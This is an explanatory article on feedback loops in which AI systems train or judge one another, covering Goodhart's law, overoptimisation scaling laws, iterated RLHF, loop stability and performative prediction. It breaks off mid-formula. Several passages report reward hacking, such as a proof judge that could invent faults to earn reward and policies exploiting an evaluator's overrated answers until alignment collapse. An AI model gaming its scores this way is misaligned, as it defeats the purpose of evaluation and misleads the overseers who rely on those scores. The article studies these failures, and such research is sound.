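# AI systems that optimise one another, and why they can settle on bad solutions

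## What does it mean for AI systems to tune each other?

Two AI systems tune each other when the behaviour of each one changes the other's training, goals, data or code. In a simple case, one language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, acts as a writer, and another acts as a judge that scores the writer's texts. Engineers adjust the writer until its texts get higher scores. Then they adjust the judge using the writer's new texts, and adjust the writer again.

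The Chinese company DeepSeek built a system of this kind for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model attempt proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. They trained a judge to reproduce these marks, then trained a writer to produce proofs that the judge marks highly. As the writer improved, it produced proofs whose errors the judge could miss in a single reading. These proofs were valuable for training the judge further, but they had to be labelled first. Mathematicians initially did this with help from the judge's own analyses, and in the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced them entirely. The judge analysed each proof several times, and further model runs checked whether the faults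 it reported were real. The proof received the lowest mark given in any analysis if enough confirmed analyses supported that mark, or a 1 if no reported fault held up.

Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, its parameters, so that its outputs change in a desired way. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, which in this example is the proof writer. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. It can be a judge that writes out its reasons, a reward model that outputs only a number, or an ordinary program that runs tests. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. DeepSeek wanted correct proofs and used the judge's scores as a proxy for correctness when training the writer.

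### Two update rules

Write Pₜ for the state of the policy after round t, and Eₜ for the state of the evaluator. A loop is an arrangement with two update rules of this form:

Pₜ₊₁ = f(Pₜ, Eₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Pₜ)

Here f and g are the two training procedures. The policy's next state depends on the evaluator's current state and vice versa, and there is no loop if either dependence is missing.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, write their system as a pair of rules like these. One rule updates the harness, the software around a language model that controls its instructions, tools and memory. The other updates a pool of rubrics, which are written criteria for good behaviour. Neither rule changes a model's parameters. The system runs the harness on a set of tasks, revises the rubrics in response to its failures, and uses the revised rubrics to direct the next edit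 of the harness. The harness update therefore uses rubrics from the same round, a small departure from the general form.

Real loops differ in when each model updates. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. *ARCO* (2026), a method for agents that work in many steps, updates the policy and evaluator on the same outputs. For the first few passes, its policy learns only from the final outcome of each task, which gives the evaluator time to catch up before the policy learns from its scores. Both methods are loops because changes to one model affect how the other is trained, which in turn affects the first model's later training.

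Some arrangements look like loops but aren't. *EvoLM* (2026) includes a comparison run in which a rubric generator first learns against a frozen policy, and the policy then learns against the frozen rubric generator, so the generator's training affects the policy's but not the reverse. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained. Its criteria change during training, with a new one added every 100 steps and given half of the total weight, but the policy cannot affect this schedule.

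The simplest contrast to mutual tuning is a single optimiser with a fixed score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on such labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

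One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The curve is a parabola. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β it has vanished. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar rise and fall, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

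When the evaluator is fixed, someone who can sample the true goal can find the peak and stop there. But if the evaluator also learns, α and β may change between rounds, and the old peak may no longer be the right place to stop.

People build loops anyway because a fixed evaluator becomes outdated. *EvoLM* argues that static criteria cannot adapt to the new outputs a policy produces as it learns, and in its tests alternating training beat the run with frozen partners. The argument is good as far as it goes, but an evaluator that adapts to the policy can still fail to track what people want. Chen and colleagues let only part of the evaluation change. Their rubrics diagnose weaknesses and change every round, but they keep an edit to the harness only if it raises the score on a separate, fixed set of validation tasks by more than 0.05.

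### Five ways to couple two systems

Marks are one channel through which systems can change each other. There are at least five:

- One system grades the other. In *Cooper* (2025) a reward model scores a policy's answers, and answers that pass a rule-based check then serve as the reward model's examples of correct work.
- One system sets the other's problems. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) has a generator write mathematics problems for a solver, and counts the solver's failure as a sign of difficulty only after a check that the problem is valid.
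- Both compete in a shared environment. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses poker, where each player's best bet depends on how the others bet and on what they infer from the betting.
- One system learns from the other's outputs. Before their joint training begins, both models in *ARCO* learn from the recorded work of a commercial teacher model.
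- One system edits the other's code or training run. The harness edits of Chen and colleagues belong here: a language model rewrites the software that an agent runs on.

Any of these couplings can be one-way. The teacher in ARCO doesn't learn from its pupils, so that coupling isn't a loop, but it would become one if the teacher's next version trained on text the pupils wrote. A system can also combine couplings. DeepSeek's judge grades the writer and learns from the writer's outputs, and each round's writer starts as a copy of that round's judge.

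### Goodhart's law

People knew how proxies can fail long before language models existed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four forms.

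Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then picking the highest proxy values also favours large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of the effect when goal and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected goal rises by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy, equal to the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better than average. A higher score still means a better answer on expectation, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score fell.

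El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising a proxy too much is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which version holds depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. A long-tailed distribution of gaps, in which very large ones are relatively common, favours the strong version.

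In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so readings that predicted damage well in ordinary weather stop doing so in a hurricane. The standard example for language models is length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart accounts for most of the fall they measured, but this is their interpretation of the curve and they didn't test it separately.

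Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the system and the action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planner picks a windy site from past measurements and fills it with windmills, which slow the wind. Answer length can fail as a proxy for quality in the same way. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a policy that pads its answers gets the length without the information. The padding doesn't improve the answers at any length, even within the training range.

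Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a well-known, possibly invented story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Gao and colleagues did not expect this form in their experiments because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. Their own models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the warning matters more now than it did in 2022.

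A loop changes the picture because the proxy no longer stays put. Gao and colleagues worked out what periodic retraining of the evaluator should be worth. Split the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by

β · d · log k

This assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. On their reading, retraining recovers some of the extremal loss and leaves the regressional loss unchanged.

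The calculation also assumes fresh human feedback in each round, but DeepSeek's last two rounds had none. One model there had learned both to judge proofs and to check those judgements, so an error common to both tasks could pass through the relabelling into the next judge. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert opinion, which is some reassurance about the rounds they checked. Manheim had already raised the general worry about self-play, where a system learns against itself and its feedback can reinforce its own mistakes. He also describes other failures that arise only among several optimising agents.

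### Reward hacking, collapse and failure to learn

Three different problems often go by the same name. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It needs only one learner and one flawed score, with no loop, and the learner can be an evaluator. For example, the first reward for DeepSeek's judge depended, apart from formatting, only on how close its mark came to the expert's. A judge could therefore earn full reward on a bad proof by giving the right low mark and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues closed this gap by adding a second-level checker, which scores whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark.

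Collapse is a failure of the whole loop, in which the outputs have become degenerate while scores are high or flat. Suppose that a writer finds one stock paragraph that its judge scores highly, and engineers then retrain the judge on texts that contain little else. The judge can't learn to tell good writing from bad from those texts, and the scores no longer push the writer to change. This can happen without either model exploiting a particular flaw in the scoring. *ARCO* guards against one cause of collapse by tying the wording of the evaluator's criteria to a reference model, so that the criteria don't drift toward whatever yields convenient scores.

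In a plain failure to learn, the policy doesn't improve because the score carries no usable information. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) produced this failure deliberately. A model's accuracy rose steadily when rubrics that it had proposed itself were used to score its reasoning. When random numbers between 0 and 1 replaced those scores, accuracy failed to improve and dropped suddenly at around 200 steps. The drop wasn't hacking, since no way of answering could earn more than any other. Too little data has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and optimising against them brought correspondingly little improvement.

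A score from inside the loop is not enough to distinguish reward hacking from real progress. After DeepSeek added the second-level checker, the average quality of the judge's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the checker, which measured that quality, had also supplied part of the judge's training reward. The judge's accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same. Better evidence for the finished system comes from its competition proofs, which mathematicians marked by hand. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

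## Why can a solution that is optimal for both systems be bad for people?

Suppose engineers train a writer only to get high marks from a judge, and train the judge by treating the writer's latest texts as examples of good work. Both systems can then succeed completely on texts that nobody wants to read. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Each system's objective refers only to the other's behaviour.
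2. What people want appears in neither objective.
3. Every state in which the two fit each other perfectly is therefore optimal for both, including states that are worthless to people.

Top scores on both sides are no evidence of a good outcome, because the good states and the worthless ones are tied. This doesn't show that loops end badly. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a related result for a single model, splitting the true reward into the training reward and a missing part. If two kinds of answer earn the same training reward but one does better on the missing part, a policy that settles on the other is optimal in training but strictly worse on the true reward. For example, a model rewarded only for correct answers gets no extra reward for following the user's formatting instructions. A second adaptable system makes such ties easier to reach, because the evaluator can also change until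 a poor answer earns full marks.

### A toy writer and judge

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A writer puts a share s of its effort into style and the remaining 1 − s into quality. A judge gives weight w to style and 1 − w to quality. The score is

ws + (1 − w)(1 − s)

and both systems update to raise it. The slope of the score is 2w − 1 in the writer's direction and 2s − 1 in the judge's. The writer therefore shifts toward whatever the judge weights more heavily, and the judge shifts toward whatever the writer does more of.

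When s = w = 0, the writer optimises only for quality, the judge marks only quality, and the score is 1. When s = w = 1, both have switched to style and the score is again 1, but quality, which is 1 − s, is 0 instead of 1. Both solutions are fixed points, because neither system can raise the score any further.

The writer starts at s = 0.50 and the judge at w = 0.51, a one-percentage-point bias toward style. In each step, each moves by 0.1 times its own slope, and neither can go below 0 or above 1.

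| Step | s | w | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.531 | 0.502 | 0.470 |
| 20 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.573 | 0.308 |
| 25 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.023 |
| 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who watches only the score sees slow progress and then a breakthrough, even though quality falls throughout. If the judge starts at 0.49 instead, the pair follows the mirror-image path to the good corner. In general, the pair ends at the bad corner if s + w starts above 1 and at the good corner if it starts below 1. Swapping "style" and "quality" leaves the score formula unchanged, so nothing in the formula can favour the good corner over the bad one. An outside check on quality would break this symmetry.

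If the judge never changes and w stays at 0.51, the writer still moves entirely to style, but it takes 250 steps and ends with a score of only 0.51. Quality is therefore lost even with a fixed judge. A changing judge makes the decline about ten times faster and produces a perfect final score instead of a mediocre one that might have prompted someone to investigate.

The toy model exaggerates in some ways. It makes style and quality compete for the same effort, although real texts can have both, and its linear score always pushes to an extreme. Whether a real loop settles at all depends on its update rules.

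### Does human data put the goal back?

Few real loops fully satisfy the first two steps of the argument. DeepSeek's judge learned from marks given by mathematicians, and language models learn from human writing before anyone uses them as writers or judges. Human preferences can therefore influence a loop through the models it starts with, and through any human labels that stay in the objective during training.

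A good start can be enough for the toy pair to reach the good corner. From s = w = 0.4, it gets there in nine steps, because the coupling amplifies a lean toward quality as readily as a lean toward style. This is a serious objection to the argument, since engineers don't choose their models' starting points at random. But if something later pushes the pair over the line s + w = 1, nothing in the score brings it back, even if it started well.

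Much then depends on what the evaluator has learned from people. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that reward models trained on human preferences may reward length and lists instead of quality, and that training a policy on these models amplifies the bias. In the toy example, this corresponds to a judge that favours style even though all its data came from people.

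The data can also mislead even when every human choice is sensible. A traveller may prefer being at the airport to being at home because the airport leads to a holiday. A system that learns rewards from such choices may conclude that being at the airport is good in itself, and keep the traveller there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a small constructed example. When people judge situations partly by what those situations lead to, standard reward learning produces a reward that mixes means and ends, and the policy that is best for this learned reward does badly on the true one. Even a slight mixture is enough in that example, but it was built to show the effect and doesn't indicate how common the effect is.

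In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally that a gap between proxy and goal is inevitable. A trained model misses its objective because it can't represent every function, its data are finite and training stops before the optimum. A reward model is itself a trained model, so it has all three faults before any policy starts to optimise it. They also conclude that nobody can tell in advance how far a proxy can be optimised before the goal suffers. They consider it plausible that strong optimisation harms the goal by default, but this is a judgement about which case applies. The mathematical results they rely on include a case where extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the gap, and optimisation remains useful.

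For most real systems, the second step of the argument therefore needs a weaker claim, that the goal is present but only as an imperfect copy. Two systems can still converge on the copy's errors. The damage depends on how large those errors are and whether anything corrects them later.

### Does every kind of agreement pay equally?

The third step assumes that all perfect fits are equally good. Whether that is true depends on how the score rewards agreement. Economists and computer scientists have studied this question in work on peer prediction, a way of paying people for honest reports, such as reviews, when nobody can check the reports against the truth. Each person's payment depends on how their report relates to the reports of others.

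Honest reporting can be a Nash equilibrium of such a scheme, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. But *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that there may be other equilibria, including one where everybody gives the same fixed answer whatever they have seen, and that the honest equilibrium typically doesn't pay the most. The paper redesigns the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in a symmetric setting with two possible observations.

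*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) handles more than two possible observations by comparing reports over several items. In schemes of this kind, reviewers gain credit for matching on the same item and lose credit for matching on different items. Two reviewers who call everything "good" match as often on different items as on the same one, so they earn no net credit. Under the paper's scheme, no equilibrium earns reviewers more credit than honest reporting, and honest reporting earns strictly more than any strategy that doesn't involve looking at the item.

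So a well-designed score can rule out the simplest kind of agreement without access to the truth, but it can't rule out the agreement in the toy example. Style varies from text to text, so a writer and judge that attend only to style would match more often on the same text than on different ones, and would earn credit for it.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when agents can observe more than one signal about an item, no universal peer-prediction scheme can make honesty the most attractive equilibrium for them in every setting where honest reports are obtainable. It also proves that if a scheme sometimes checks reports against the truth, paying agents only on the basis of those checks requires less frequent checking than also comparing agents with each other. These theorems concern agents who choose strategies for payment, and a training procedure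 might never find the best-paying equilibrium. They do show that the third step holds for particular scores but is not a general law.

### Failures that need more than one agent

Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case where an agent that could do well in some circumstances behaves in a way that harms its own outcome, because of the actions of one or more other agents. The definition doesn't require malice. In Manheim's account, each agent optimises a metric that is a proxy for its goal, and the harm is to the goal. The toy writer and judge both succeed by the score alone, so they fail in this sense only if we count quality as their goal.

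He distinguishes five modes of failure:

- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, where a proxy that used to work stops working.
- **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Scientists who would all benefit from each other's research may spend their effort competing for the same grants.
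- **Adversarial optimisation:** an opponent exploits the weak points in a victim's model of the world, as when a trader makes trades that trick others into buying and then profits from the price change.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent feeds false evidence to a victim or hides true evidence from it. Fake reviews in a rating system are an example.
- **Goal co-option:** an opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on and alters its reward, its data or its outputs.

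Adversarial optimisation, spoofing and co-option all involve an opponent. But a loop's design already includes the channels an opponent would need. The judge trains on the writer's texts, so if those texts give a distorted picture of good work, the writer can unintentionally mislead the judge.

Manheim illustrates accidental steering with a threshold model. Each agent i controls one variable xᵢ, which is also its metric. The goal is the same for all of them:

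G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T

G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

With three agents, a = 0 and T = 10, the sum and the goal are both 9 when each metric is 3. If every agent improves its metric to 4, the sum rises to 12 but the goal falls to −12.

If the agents move one at a time, the first agent's step takes the sum to exactly 10 and raises the goal to 10. The second agent then takes a step of the same size, and the goal drops to −11. It had no warning, because agents in this model can't see each other's variables. Manheim compares this with overfishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large.

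In this model the goal rises with the metrics until the threshold, so any test below the threshold would confirm that the metrics are good proxies. In the toy example, quality starts to fall almost at once, so there is no similar range where tests would be reassuring. Testing each system separately would not reliably catch either problem.

### Optimising against a fixed evaluator

The best measurements of overoptimisation come from the simpler case in which the evaluator stays fixed. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger proxies produced better gold scores and a smaller β, the constant that governs the gold score's decline. One pass over four times as many comparisons also gave substantially better results, whereas four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A larger policy did not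 overoptimise more. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters rose less than that of one with 1.2 billion, and it peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

That distance is hard to compare across methods. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises its square root, d, only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. A limit on d that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

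The measured decline also leaves out any gap between human labels and what people really want, because these experiments used the gold model as the truth. Gao and colleagues mention one such gap, where labellers choose an option that only appears to match their intent.

Later work found a similar pattern in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a known shortcut, changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but it did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

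The 2022 work had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. Suppose that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and says nothing about the rest. The best that any policy can do with the data is to pick the best answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt, then

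gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling on the gain. With p = 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the ceiling set by the data only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds the data term, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. The bound doesn't determine whether performance then stays flat or falls.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could support on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for very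 slow growth than for the exact formula. They did not test human labels or train a policy.

If a judge's new labels are computed only from its earlier labels, they add to the number of comparisons without adding information about the true rewards. The selection model therefore implies that running such a loop for more rounds doesn't change the ceiling, although Aouad and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

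### When the evaluator also moves

Whether retraining the evaluator helps depends first on where the new labels come from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the favourable case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters produced new pairs of answers, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them, and a small proxy reward model learned from the labels. The gold model stood in for people, so the labels gave the proxy new information about the goal in every round.

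The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive when the policy had restarted from the original model. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The gains also shrink in the βd log k formula of Gao and colleagues, from 0.69βd in the second round to 0.29βd in the fourth. The formula matches these results only loosely, because it divides a single optimisation run into stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy from the original model each round.

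Without that restart, each round continued from the previous policy, which overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Correct labels were therefore not enough to repair a policy that had already overoptimised. Keeping all the earlier comparisons also worked better than using only the newest.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, explain how retraining can even make matters worse. A policy's answers affect its reward today, and they also affect the reward model that will score it tomorrow. For a policy that takes both into account, the effective reward for answer y to prompt x is

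r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here r is the reward model's score after it has adapted to the policy, I describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if retraining gave this answer slightly more weight, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward fastest. The second term is positive when the shift would raise the policy's average reward and negative when it would lower it.

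Standard training uses only r. The policy therefore learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers then dominate the data for the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, in which low-quality answers keep receiving high scores and retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits.

It may seem odd that adding the second term should help, since it appears to reward a policy for manipulating its evaluator. It helps in their analysis because the retraining labels are correct. In a simplified version, the second term becomes

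−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where U is the true value of the answer and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. An overrated answer, with r above U, gets a penalty, and an underrated one gets a bonus. If the labels came from the evaluator itself, the difference r − U would give way to a difference near zero, and the correction would disappear. The foresight is only as good as the labels.

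In a small simulation with a known true value, the standard policy first approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true value, and standard training worked much better with a larger one. Gauthier and colleagues also tested a language model with 1 billion parameters on 817 questions about common misconceptions, and used another model to choose the better answer. The version that computed the correction from correct labels won 440 comparisons against standard training and lost 256. A more practical version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. The correction seems to help, but its modest advantage doesn't show that the standard model had collapsed.

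Wolf and colleagues found that retraining narrowed the gap, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it could entrench errors, even though both groups gave the reward model correct labels in every round. What each group kept between rounds may explain much of the difference. In their best runs, Wolf and colleagues kept every earlier comparison and restarted the policy. Gauthier and colleagues trained their simulated reward model on only the 50 most recent examples and continued training the existing policy.

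## When does a loop settle, cycle or run away?

Suppose a loop is at a fixed point, where no update changes either system, and an odd batch of data moves one system slightly away from it. The loop settles back if each round shrinks the disturbance and runs away if each round enlarges it. If the disturbance stays the same size, the loop can cycle around the fixed point.

If a single number describes the loop, let uₜ be its distance from the fixed point after round t. For small disturbances,

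uₜ₊₁ = m · uₜ

With m = 0.5, about a thousandth of the disturbance remains after ten rounds. With m = 1.5, it has grown 58-fold.

Two systems need four such numbers. Write u for a small deviation of the policy and v for a small deviation of the evaluator:

uₜ₊₁ = a·uₜ + b·vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = c·uₜ + d·vₜ

The table of a, b, c and d is the loop's Jacobian. a and d measure how much of each system's own deviation carries over to the next round, while b and c measure how strongly each system responds to the other. Most disturbances change their proportions of u and v from round to round, but certain mixtures only grow or shrink. The Jacobian multiplies each of these by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue. If every disturbance rotates, no such mixture exists, and the eigenvalues are a pair of complex numbers whose size gives the growth per round.

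The loop settles after any small disturbance if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. If even one has an absolute value above 1, almost every small disturbance grows. In the toy writer and judge, the eigenvalues at the midpoint are 1.2 for a shared lean and 0.8 for a difference between the two, which is why a tiny shared lean toward style took over.

If each system stays where it is unless the other pushes it, then a = d = 1 and the eigenvalues are 1 ± √(bc). When b and c have the same sign, the systems reinforce each other and one eigenvalue exceeds 1. When the signs differ, the disturbance rotates and both eigenvalues have size √(1 + |bc|), which also exceeds 1. So two systems that update at the same time can't settle through their influence on each other alone, and at least one needs its own pull toward the fixed point.

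### Two pricing programs

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking millions of dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by watching the prices every day. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

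0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

That is growth of about 27% a day, enough to double a price in three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the second seller's then fell to $134.97. Under the same two rules, it would take about 51 rounds to climb from $134.97 back to the peak.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first seller apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order, so it needed a markup.

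The two rules together caused the problem, and a smaller markup would not have fixed it. With the multipliers the sellers used, only a price of zero satisfies both rules. If the second seller had used a multiplier below about 1.0017, the product of the two multipliers would have been less than 1 and both prices would have fallen toward zero. A product of exactly 1 would have kept the prices where they started. No choice of multipliers leads to a reasonable price from every starting point, because neither rule takes into account what the book costs or what buyers will pay. These programs followed fixed rules, unlike the pricing programs that learn to collude.

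### Two players with opposite goals

A standard example of cycling has two players who each control one number. One player changes x to make the product xy smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ

Squaring and adding the two equations gives the new squared distance from the solution. The terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, leaving

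xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²)

So every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step. The players circle the solution once in about 63 steps and end up 37% further from it. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown about 145-fold.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, the players need 10,000 steps to go round as many times, and their distance from the solution grows by about 65%. The order of the updates matters more. If the second player responds to the first player's new x, the eigenvalues have a size of exactly 1 for any η below 2. The players then go round indefinitely, without approaching the solution or drifting away from it.

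This game is also a very small generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces artificial data such as images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real data. Here, every real data point is the number 0, and the generator produces a single number x. The discriminator gives any number z a "fakeness" score of yz, and adjusts y to push the fake's score above the real data's. Real data always scores 0 and the fake scores xy, so the discriminator maximises xy and the generator minimises it. If x starts at 1, the discriminator makes y positive. The generator then lowers x, but y is still positive when x reaches 0, so x keeps falling below 0 until y turns negative.

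Real GANs have more complicated objectives, which can damp this rotation, and many train successfully. But the small example shows that a GAN can fail to reach an ideal solution even when one exists and both networks follow their gradients exactly.

Damping works well against rotation. If each step also shrinks x and y by a fraction k, the eigenvalues have size √((1 − k)² + η²), and with η = 0.1 the loop settles once k exceeds about 0.005. Two systems that reinforce each other with the same strength need k above 0.1, twenty times as much. Unequal step sizes, a remedy engineers sometimes propose, don't help in the undamped xy game because the eigenvalues still exceed 1 in size.

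### Models that change their own data

A model can also be in a loop with the people who respond to it. Manheim describes a program that predicts more crime in areas with large minority populations. More police go there and find more crime. The program then trains on the resulting records, which reinforces the original assumption. Researchers call this effect performativity, and the usual way to cope with it is to retrain the model on the new data, deploy it, and repeat. The mathematics is the same whether the second system in the loop is a population or another AI system.

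Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. The data are ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The distance between two datasets here is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one set into the other. Two properties of the loss, the error that training minimises, also matter. Let L be the most that the loss's slope can change when the data move by one unit, and let c be the loss's smallest curvature. For a single model to settle under retraining, *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) requires

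ε < c / L

When two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εL. Since the loss has a curvature of at least c, the best-fitting models for the two datasets differ by at most εL/c. If this ratio is below 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to a fixed point. ε, L and c all describe the worst case, so a loop that violates this condition may still settle.

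The fixed point is called performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best fit to the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after accounting for how the data respond to it. The two can differ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Software predicts how many days a repair will take, and mechanics treat the prediction as a deadline. A forecast of θ days leads to repairs that take 10 + 0.5θ days on average, with a variance of θ. Retraining sets the next forecast to this average. The forecasts start at zero and go to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. At 20 the average repair takes 20 days, so retraining changes nothing.

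The expected squared error of a forecast is

(10 − 0.5θ)² + θ

The expected squared error is 20 at the stable point and 19 at the optimal point, θ = 18. Retraining doesn't stay at 18, because repairs would then take 19 days on average and the next forecast would move to 19. Customers may prefer a different forecast altogether. A forecast of zero days would be inaccurate, with an expected squared error of 100, but the repairs would be done in 10 days. Neither settling nor a perfect score is therefore evidence of a good outcome.

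### When the feedback is strong

The condition above covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model's influence on its data is large. In his basic case, the average outcome is

a·q + b·p

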